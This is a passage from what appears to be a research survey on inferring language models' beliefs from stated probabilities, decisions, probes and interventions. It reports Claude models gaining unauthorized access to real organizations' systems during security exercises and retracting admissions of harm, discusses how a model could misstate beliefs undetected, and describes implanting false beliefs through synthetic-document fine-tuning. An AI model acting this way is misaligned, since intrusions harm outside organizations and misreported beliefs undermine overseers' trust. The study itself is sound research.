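Let *z*, between 0 and 1, be the model's degree of belief that some event is true in a particular case, for example that a given patient has kidney disease. The language model answers several questions about the case in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder assume that once *z* is fixed, these answers are independent, which is the same assumption that the log-odds rule makes about channels. For a yes/no decision $a_j$, they use

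$$\text{logit}\, P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\, \text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where logit(*z*) is the log-odds, log(*z*/(1 − *z*)). The slope $\beta_j$ measures how sharply the decision responds to the belief. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) equals $-\alpha_j/\beta_j$, and this point is its decision threshold. Requiring a positive slope means that "yes" always becomes more likely as *z* rises.

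For a stated probability, they use a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1:

$$a_{\text{prob}} \mid z \sim \text{Beta}\big(z\phi,\ (1-z)\phi\big)$$

The statements have mean *z*, and a larger $\phi$ keeps them closer to *z*. This formula puts *z* on a probability scale. With decisions alone, we could stretch or squeeze *z* and adjust the thresholds to match.

The training cases determine the thresholds, the slopes, $\phi$ and how common each value of *z* is. For a new case, these stay fixed and Bayes' theorem gives the belief:

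$$P(z \mid a_1,\dots,a_k) \propto P(z) \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(a_j \mid z)$$

For the refused bet, suppose for simplicity that *z* is either 0.3 or 0.6, that both are equally likely beforehand, that $\phi$ is 10 and that the slope for the bet is 2. The statement "60%" is 6.75 times as probable if *z* is 0.6 as if it is 0.3, so on its own it raises the probability that *z* is 0.6 from 50% to 87%. The effect of the refusal depends on how the model has treated such bets before. If its threshold is one third, as the payoffs imply, it would refuse 10% of the time at 0.6 and 58% of the time at 0.3, so the refusal lowers the 87% to 54%. If it usually takes these bets only when *z* is above 0.7, it would refuse 71% of the time at 0.6 and 97% at 0.3, so the refusal lowers the 87% only to 83% and is compatible with the statement.

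A good fit is meaningful because choices are required to rise with *z*. Thirteen yes/no decisions can form 8,192 different patterns. Without any restriction, one could divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 8,192 slices and assign a pattern to each, so that some value of *z* would fit any behavior, however incoherent. If every decision can only change from no to yes as *z* rises, only 14 patterns are possible, apart from noise.

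Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choice, so a model's decisions alone would also not be enough to identify its belief.

### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of other language models playing Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the hidden werewolves and vote them out. The tested models had the information available to one player who wasn't a werewolf, and judged whether another player was. In the third, they read the materials of a social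 science survey experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average response.

Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model had to give a probability, once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once by choosing one of five ranges. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to recommend screening. Twelve of these decision prompts included either a probability threshold for acting, a bet, or a statement of how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. A bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 breaks even at a probability of 1/(*r* + 1), so *r* values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The other two formats used matching values, so the 12 prompts presented the same four problems in three versions.

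Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. On these, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends the AUROC to answers with more than two values, and by R², the share of variation in the answers that the predictions explain. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² was between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower.

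Adding a second latent number, or allowing more flexible curves between *z* and the answers, hardly changed the accuracy. If the models had stated one probability and acted on another that varied separately from case to case, a second number should have improved accuracy.

In these tests, the statistical model had already seen how each language model responded to each prompt in other cases, and had fitted a separate threshold for every prompt. A harder test used the threshold $\tau_j$ implied by the prompt, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ throughout:

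$$\text{logit}\, P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau_j)]$$

Smolin and Wilder fitted this version on two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third. They then held out a domain in the same way, and finally a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, AUROCs stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, while predictions for weaker models became much less accurate. This is stronger evidence for a common belief than the first test, since a habit specific to betting prompts, for example, wouldn't help predict decisions about error costs. The transfer wasn't perfect, though. When they inferred *z* only from the probability answers, R² for Werewolf games was lower if they fitted on the other two domains.

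Every prompt also told the model to reason before answering, so a capable model could write down an estimate and compare it with the threshold, which makes coherent decisions easier. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that reasoning makes a difference. They gave models tables of past cases from which the correct probability could be worked out, then asked for that probability and for decisions at nine thresholds. A coherent model should switch from yes to no at most once as the threshold rises, and the point where it switches reveals its belief. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always met this condition. With reasoning turned off, it did so in 82 to 90% of cases, depending on difficulty, and its stated beliefs matched the revealed ones less closely.

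Poor decisions explain at least part of that gap. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.5 the probability, it reliably chose the right action with medium reasoning, but only 87 to 90% of the time without reasoning. A tester who inferred the model's belief from one decision made without reasoning would sometimes be wrong, even though the model had been told the correct probability.

### How much a stated probability reveals

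Asking 16 questions about every belief takes a lot of compute, so Smolin and Wilder checked how much predictive performance a tester loses by asking only for a numerical probability. They measured how far concordance rose above chance when they inferred *z* from that number alone, and compared this with the rise when they used all the other answers. The single number retained over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models, but much less for weak models.

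This result measures how well the stated probability ranks cases, which it can do well even if it is on the wrong scale. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act in the equivalent threshold problem, as in the example of the model that gives 60% and declines. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this difference. They conclude that these models may still have degrees of belief, but not ones that work like probabilities in every decision. The strongest models were largely free of these framing effects.

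Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, apply a stricter test. They ask whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions, without assuming anything about the model's preferences. Two conditions must hold. The first, sufficiency, requires the stated probability to contain all the information about the truth that the model's decision reveals. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If the diagnosed patients have the disease more often than the rest, the decisions contain information that the 30% left out. The second, monotonicity, requires that as the stated probability rises, the model shifts toward actions that are better if the patient is ill.

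Yamin and colleagues prove that some roughly rational agent who sincerely believed the stated probabilities would produce the same data if and only if both conditions hold. They tested the conditions on four medical diagnosis tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, but most of the failures were modest. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Monotonicity held clearly in nine combinations and failed clearly in one.

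Sufficiency can fail even when a model's stated probability and its decision are both sincere. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the stated probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If a stated probability is the belief plus random noise, a decision based on the same belief will add information. A latent variable allows for this by treating the stated probability as one noisy measurement. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar sufficiency check on the inferred *z*, and for capable models the remaining violation averaged below 5% on their scale. But that check is easier to pass because they inferred *z* partly from the same decisions.

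*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a link between stated confidence and decisions. The models could answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing, so the best policy was to answer only if confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a 10-point penalty. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, and its decisions matched this policy only 26% of the time. Across ten models, that rate ranged from 12 to 62%. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

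These models are older than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's test, and they faced a different kind of decision. A model answers the user's question whether or not it chooses to screen a patient, but abstaining leaves the question unanswered, which training may have discouraged. The result shows that the models didn't follow the stated payoffs. It is weaker evidence about whether they had beliefs, because a decision that always comes out the same way can't distinguish one belief from another. A behavioral test needs decisions that the model doesn't always make the same way.

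When models do abstain, their stated confidence is more informative. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares how well confidence predicts whether a model will abstain and whether its answer will be correct on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For GPT-4o, numerical confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 for abstention and 0.60 for correctness. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. Stated confidence that poorly predicts correctness may still be a fair measure of belief, since a model also acts on its mistaken beliefs.

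### Beliefs that change during reasoning

A model can form a different belief each time it considers the same case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without giving a probability. They then asked for a probability in five copies of each conversation. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

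In a larger version, they asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still predicted answers given after another, so the beliefs had much in common. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when all the answers came after the same piece of reasoning.

A model's self-report and its decision can conflict even if both were accurate when given, because the model's belief may have changed in between. The coding model that said it was 95% sure of its leap-year function may have lowered that estimate after more reasoning, before it wrote a second calculation. A tester who wants to compare a self-report with a decision should copy the conversation at one point, then ask for the self-report in one copy and the decision in the other. Both answers then start from the same reasoning, and neither can influence the other.

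### Stated reasons are less reliable

A model may report a probability well and still be wrong about why it made a decision. Freedman and Toni compared models' stated reasons with their choices between two drugs, two policies or two software tools. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

For every model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression that gave each attribute a weight. They multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options' ratings on that attribute to get its contribution to the choice. The inferred driver is the attribute that contributed most toward the predicted option. The regressions predicted 80.4% of choices in new problems, but the models named the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time.

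Mismatches were more common when the regression's top two contributions were close. They occurred in 42% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gap and 11% in the quarter with the largest. To test which attribute affected the choice, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute's ratings from the prompt. Removing the attribute the regression had inferred changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The regression was therefore the better guide to what affected the choice, although the named attribute often mattered too. When one of the four attributes was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

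Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief", after the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that to believe something is to show stable patterns in outward behavior. They claim only that in these simple choices a model acts as if it had steady priorities which it can only partly report. This suggests that the past recommendations of the model that interviews job candidates would be better evidence of what it values than the reasons it gives, provided there are enough recommendations to fit a regression.

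### Lies and roles

The tested models had no reason to lie in these experiments. Even in Werewolf, where the players deceive one another, the models only read the transcripts and answered questions about them. The high concordance therefore shows that a model's statements and decisions agree when it has no reason to lie.

The method could expose a lie if the model misstates its belief about a few players but votes on what it really thinks, because its statements and decisions will then conflict. A uniform distortion is harder to catch. Suppose a model always states half its real probability. The Beta formula ties *z* to the stated numbers, so *z* will also be about half the real belief. If the model correctly switches its decision at a real probability of one third, the threshold will then appear to be one sixth. The fit could remain excellent, and the only clue would be thresholds that are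 too low in all three framings, which a general readiness to say yes would also cause.

The method can't detect the false number if the model bases both its statements and its decisions on it. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could likewise misreport its beliefs and still pass their tests. The decisions in all these studies are hypothetical, so a model loses nothing by making them match its false statements.

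Training can also make a model's statements and decisions diverge without any deception. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to decide when to issue hail warnings, rewarding only good decisions. Its avoidable losses fell by 18% of the largest possible loss, but the part of those losses due to inaccurate stated probabilities fell by only 2%. When they rewarded only accurate probabilities, the part due to inaccurate probabilities fell by 12.5%, but total losses from decisions fell by only 2.4%. A conflict between a model's statements and decisions may therefore reflect which of them the developer trained.

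None of these methods uses activations. In principle, a probe's output could be added to the formula for *z* as a seventeenth answer, with its own slope and noise. But a probe trained to predict which patients have kidney disease would pull *z* toward the truth, even when the model's belief is wrong. Yamin and colleagues raise this concern about probes in general, because the training labels bring in information from outside the model.

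Role-play is a problem even when the tester doesn't suspect the model of lying. If a prompt tells the model to answer as a doctor who thinks kidney disease is very rare, a capable model can lower its stated probabilities, decline the bets and recommend fewer tests. A single low *z* would fit all 16 answers and correctly predict what the model does while it plays the doctor. To find out what the model would say after the role ends, the tester would have to ask again without the prompt.

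## What agents encode, say and do in games

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's belief from its answers and decisions, without looking at its activations. Games make it easier to compare all three, because the experimenters deal the cards or pick the secret word and so know the hidden facts. They can train a probe to read such a fact from a player's activations, ask the player about it, and work out the best move for a player who knew it.

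### Three games with hidden facts

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu made this comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. In their simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and a table gives the points for each combination. The model receives the table and the results of every past round, but not the fixed probability with which its opponent plays A. In a three-player version of poker with a 20-card deck, the other players' cards are hidden. In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know. The chameleon tries to blend in while the others try to identify it.

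The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model moves. For the self-report, Sobotka and colleagues gave the model the same game history and asked about the hidden fact. The probes were more accurate than the self-reports for four of the five facts tested: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of the game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. Self-reports were more accurate for the secret word, but for that fact the researchers had no trained probe and only measured how closely the activations resembled the model's own representation of each candidate word.

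The comparison gave the probes an advantage. In the A-or-B games, they learned from 2,600 games labeled with the right answer, while the model had to answer without labeled examples or room to reason in its reply. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason first, gave much more accurate self-reports in almost every test. Their activations aren't public, so nobody can say whether a probe would still have beaten their self-reports. The probes' higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models were hiding what they believed.

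A probe might also work out the hidden fact itself. If the activations merely record the opponent's past moves, a probe can count the A's and estimate the opponent's strategy, even if the model never did. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained another linear predictor, as a control, on the raw information in the prompt, including past moves and payoffs. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the probe's success is little evidence that the model had worked out the strategy.

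The equilibrium is a better test. It is the pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, let *a* and *b* be a player's payoffs from A when the opponent plays A and B, and *c* and *d* the payoffs from B. If the equilibrium requires both players to mix their moves, this player should choose A with probability

$$p = \frac{d-c}{a-b-c+d}$$

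A weighted sum of the payoffs can't compute this ratio, and the control predictor did no better than chance. The probe is also linear but did much better, so the model must have done some of the calculation. The results were similar when the task was to identify which of two described types the opponent belonged to. The control rules out a probe that only extracts information given in the prompt, but the probe could still be completing a calculation that the model only partly carried out. The control also doesn't test whether the model uses the result. Sobotka and colleagues ran this control only on the A-or-B games with Llama.

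### Acting on what the activations contain

If a model's activations contain a good estimate of the opponent's strategy, the model could use it to choose its move. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that always playing the best reply to the strategy decoded by the probe would have raised Llama's expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's own play achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random moves, and these replies would have achieved 96.2% of the rest.

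The 95% counts any gain, however small, and even a model that chose the better move with 99% probability would do slightly worse than one that always chose it. However, the researchers reached the same conclusion when they considered only the model's most likely move. A more serious limitation is that the control could estimate the opponent's strategy from the raw history, so much of the gain was available to anyone who counted the opponent's moves. Best replies to the models' stated beliefs also beat their actual play, so the models failed to act on what they said as well as on what a probe could find.

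Part of the failure came from a preference for the letter A, not from the model's beliefs. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, whichever move it stood for. A tester who inferred the model's belief from one of these choices would partly be measuring this preference. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced the bias and changed the model's play considerably, but did not consistently raise its payoffs.

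Newer models act on their beliefs more reliably, at least in simple games. If GPT-5.4 mini had always chosen the best reply to its stated beliefs, its payoff would have risen in only 8.5% of two-move games, but in 28.1% of three-move games.

To test whether the decoded estimate affected play, Sobotka and colleagues steered the models along the probe's direction, as if the opponent had a different strategy. They then compared the steered play with how the model plays against an opponent who really has that strategy. Steering moved play closer to this target in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. It had no reliable effect on gpt-oss-20b in poker. It also did no better than chance in The Chameleon, but that test used the untrained direction that had already done badly as a probe.

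A model can also play well when a probe finds very little. In one version of the A-or-B game, the prompt said that the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. The models had to work out how each type would play and compare that with the history. Probes performed worst in this version, sometimes close to chance, yet when Llama had the payoffs, it chose the best reply to the opponent's true type 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded directly to the history and payoffs without identifying the type. A tester could therefore be wrong to treat its good moves as evidence of a belief about the type.

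### Splitting regret into two parts

A bad move can come from a bad estimate of the situation or from failing to act on a good one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, separate these numerically. Suppose that an agent gives probability *q*(*s*) to each possible state *s* of its surroundings, and that *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in that state. If it takes the action $\hat a$, its expected regret is

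$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\Big[\max_a Q(s,a)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[Q(s,\hat a)\big]$$

This compares the agent with someone who learns the true state before choosing. The agent doesn't have that advantage and must pick one action for all the states it considers possible. The best it can expect is $\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)]$. Subtracting this quantity and adding it back splits the regret:

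$$\Delta = \underbrace{\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,\hat a)]}_{R} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a Q(s,a)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)]}_{I}$$

*R* is the belief-action gap, the loss from not taking the action that the belief favors. *I* is the value of perfect information, the loss from not knowing the state. Neither can be negative, because the best single action is at least as good as the one taken, and choosing an action for each state is at least as good as choosing one for all states.

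The coding model gives a two-state example, since its leap-year function either works or doesn't. Suppose that calling the function is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, while writing a new calculation is worth 7 either way. The model wrote a new one. Its regret depends on which estimate of its belief we use:

| Source of the belief | Probability it works | Value of calling | Value of rewriting | *R* | *I* | Δ |
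|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.95 | 9.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 2.85 |
| Probe | 0.60 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The model acted against its belief if it believed what it said, but if its belief was closer to the probe's estimate, rewriting was the right choice and all of the regret came from uncertainty. A measured gap between belief and action is therefore reliable only if both the belief estimate and the values are accurate.

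### Before and after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues applied this split to gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a 9-by-9 grid, where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. They used probes to estimate the probabilities for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated the values with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for values that would make the agent's observed moves likely.

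They left self-reports out of the calculation because asking a question requires a separate run of the model, and the question may bring out information that the model didn't use when it chose its move.

The "before" figures come from forcing the model to move without reasoning. The held-out columns cover the 762 decisions made in states that were not in the probes' training data.

| Mean value | All steps, before | All steps, after | Held-out, before | Held-out, after |
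|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Across all steps, reasoning cut the belief-action gap by 43%, but total regret fell by only 15% because the value of perfect information rose. The agent apparently acted more consistently with its belief but became less certain of where it was.

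The increase in uncertainty is suspicious, because the prompt showed the agent the whole grid at every step. The probe identified the exact position in 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1% after. Perhaps the model's activations mostly encode its chosen move by the end of its reasoning. The higher value of perfect information would then reflect the probe's limits more than any uncertainty in the agent. In 15 matched states, the model always answered correctly when asked which neighboring cells were blocked, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the direction.

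Sobotka and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because the tasks differed. Their models had to infer an opponent's strategy from many rounds, whereas the grid agent could look at the grid again when asked about it. The agent's access to the grid also makes the researchers' reason for excluding self-reports more convincing, since a correct answer may come from looking again.

The fitted values are also uncertain. With four possible moves, they predicted 29.2% of the agent's held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. Wrong values would make some moves look inconsistent with the agent's belief when they weren't. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the gap could have fallen partly because the fit was better after reasoning.

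Some of Okcu and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on either estimate. In three cases, the agent moved into a wall although it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These are clear conflicts, but the researchers picked them from a small set of failures. In a larger test, they interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, asked it six questions about its surroundings and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers becoming correct or incorrect. Something other than a correction or a new mistake on these questions therefore caused most of the changes.

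Self-reports can improve predictions of what an agent will do, even when the reported facts rarely change. The researchers tried to predict when the agent's preferred move would change from good to bad within the next three sentences. On their measure of precision, guessing scored 0.066, a predictor using behavior scored 0.273, and adding the self-reports raised that to 0.334.

### Decodable information or belief?

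Both teams call the probe's output a belief, but they trained their probes on the true state of the game. Sobotka and colleagues define an "internal belief" as the most accurate estimate a linear probe can extract, and say it may not be a belief in the philosopher's sense. Okcu and colleagues say that a probe shows only what can be decoded.

As with a probe trained to predict kidney disease, the difference matters most when the model is wrong. A card player might remember every card played but not work out which ones are left, and wrongly assume that the ace is still in the deck. Anyone who could read the player's memory could infer that the ace had gone, and a probe trained on the truth could predict this from the same information. The more accurately the probe predicted which cards were left, the worse it would measure what the player believes.

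Training the probe on the model's own answers avoids this problem, and Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's self-report was easier to decode from its activations than the truth was. But a probe trained to predict self-reports will also predict insincere ones, and it adds little to a fused estimate that already includes the self-reports.

Sobotka and colleagues defend their use of the word "belief" by arguing that the rest of the model can easily use whatever a linear probe can read, because each later component starts by applying a linear map to the activations. If the model doesn't use an accurate estimate that is so easily available, they count this as a failure to turn belief into action. This is a good argument that the model could have used the estimate, but it doesn't show that the model believed it, since information that the model never uses fails Herrmann and Levinstein's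 use condition.

### How far interventions settle the question

Intervening on a model's activations can test whether it uses the information they encode, but a failed intervention is hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues found that adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing the whole internal state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Adding one sentence to the reasoning, saying that the model's second choice was correct, changed its preferred move in 62.5 to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it favored its first choice. The researchers don't conclude that the activations were irrelevant, because they may have edited the wrong layer or the relevant information may be spread across many directions.

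*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found in an exploratory test that a model's state just before its reasoning mentions a candidate answer strongly affects which answer it mentions next, but has almost no effect on its final answer. The test replaced that state with the state from just before a different candidate was mentioned. The model then mentioned the different candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. The paper draws no causal conclusion from steering because its steering method failed a preliminary check.

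Successful interventions can be misleading too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They divided its activations into 16,384 features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched a truth probe, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for matching the probe and 1% for random features.

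Some of the features the probe read affected the model's answers. But in one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "true" to "false", and accuracy did not improve. The features influence the model's tendency to say "true", which could differ from whether it believes the statement.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Some internal states clearly encoded the count but no longer affected the answer, while others affected the answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

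A more convincing test would change the supposed belief and look for several effects it should have. If steering makes a model playing poker believe that its opponent holds a high card, the model should fold more often with a weak hand and name a higher card when asked. Sobotka and colleagues' A-or-B game comes close. Its payoffs were random, so expecting the opponent to play A is a reason to choose A in some games and B in others. A direction that merely favored one letter shouldn't reliably move play toward the right target. The 70% success rate is therefore modest evidence that the models used the estimate as a belief about the opponent.

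### Whether Claude believed it was in a simulation

The same question arose outside the laboratory in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how the company's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic initially said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation.

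In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such a strong claim about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its new assessment used more kinds of evidence, most extensively for Claude Mythos 5. In its reasoning, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet for only 1% of its actions. When the researchers showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognize the signs, but this doesn't establish that it did so during the exercise, when it had a long history of treating everything as simulated.

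The model's answers to follow-up questions were unstable. It acknowledged possible real harm 13% of the time by default and 27% when told the answer was a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and said the environment was certainly simulated.

Anthropic also reran the model from points in the record after editing the evidence it saw. At one point, signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model took the unauthorized actions in about 45% of runs either way. Tools that translate activations into words found signs of "this is real" in 19% of the actions where the reasoning mentioned a simulation. However, these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

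The regret split helps explain why the unchanged behavior is ambiguous. If a model would act the same way whether or not its surroundings were real, perfect information is worth nothing to it, and its actions can't reveal which it believes. Mythos 5 was not completely indifferent, because it never continued by its original route after an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet. It may have thought it was probably in a simulation and been willing to act unless it was certain otherwise. It may also have had more doubt than it expressed. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant and about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

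The evidence about Claude Opus 4.7, which was involved in another of the incidents, is easier to interpret. When asked, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but also said 75% of the time that it was authorized to proceed. With added evidence that the company was real, it acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% originally. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly cases in which it read without changing anything, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. This suggests the model's actions depended on whether it thought it had permission. But a notice forbidding access is an instruction as well as evidence, so the model may have obeyed it without changing its belief about what had been allowed before.

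## Beliefs implanted by training

Anthropic's researchers couldn't check their conclusions about Mythos 5, because nobody knew independently what the model had believed. Training offers a more controlled test case. Researchers pick a false claim, train a model to believe it, and then compare the model's statements, its behavior and a probe's readings. Because the claim is false, the probe's reading also helps show whether it detects truth or the model's belief. If the model has come to believe the claim, only a probe that detects belief should classify it as true.

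Implanted beliefs also have practical uses. Researchers might want a model to believe it is working for real users, to see how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic uses the same kind of training, with documents that fit its written principles for Claude, as one step in aligning its models.

### Training a model to bake at 450°F

In synthetic-document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents set in a world where a false claim is true, and researchers train another model on them. The method comes from a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false facts, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). In most experiments, they implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

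The first step is to write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. In the cake world, bakers also use frozen butter and add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. Including reasons and consequences makes the claim more believable and specifies what else would be different. A model then lists document types, such as textbooks and news articles, comes up with ideas for each type, and writes and revises the documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact, 40 ideas for each type and between one and ten documents for each idea, which makes at least 33,000 documents.

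Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model learned to predict the text, as it had in its original training. Each synthetic document began with a special tag that the model received as input but was not trained to produce. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. Adding them made this less likely, and the model still learned the fact.

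They compared this method with two others. One was a persuasive system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), chosen from 20 that Claude had written. The other, AlphaEdit, changes a model's weights directly, for example so that the model completes the phrase about the best temperature for cakes with "450°F" instead of "350°F".

### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues measure "belief depth" in three ways. The first tests whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about heat safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The claim affects the budget only indirectly, through how long ovens last at a given temperature. A judge model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

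They then tested whether the model kept the belief when challenged. In one version, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In other versions, they asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, or had Claude argue against the claim over four turns.

Finally, they trained a truth probe on 200 statements about unrelated subjects and applied it to the implanted claim. The claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false.

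| Test | Persuasive prompt | Direct weight edit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | Mostly passes | Fails | Mostly passes |
| Challenge | Fails | Fails | Mostly passes |
| Truth probe | Mostly passes | Fails | Mostly passes |

The prompted model used the claim in its work and the probe classified the claim as true, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Behavior and a probe can therefore agree because of the prompt, without any lasting change in what the model believes.

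Slocum and colleagues had a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. They tried four ways of lengthening the reasoning, and none consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. In one case the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes and still chose 450°F. Models switched sides during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training doesn't reward models for criticizing their own firmly held beliefs, so future models might do better.

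Contradictory evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the fine-tuned models often gave up the false one. But search results supporting the false claim swayed the original model, which had not been trained on it, about as much. The test therefore measures how much a model relies on its search results as well as how firmly it holds a belief.

### Plausibility and stricter probes

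The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was before training. Fine-tuning worked well for past events that could have gone differently, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down an offer from LIV Golf, and for subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. It was less reliable for blatant falsehoods, a group that includes the cake claim. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A tester who used only one of these tasks would misjudge how settled the belief was.

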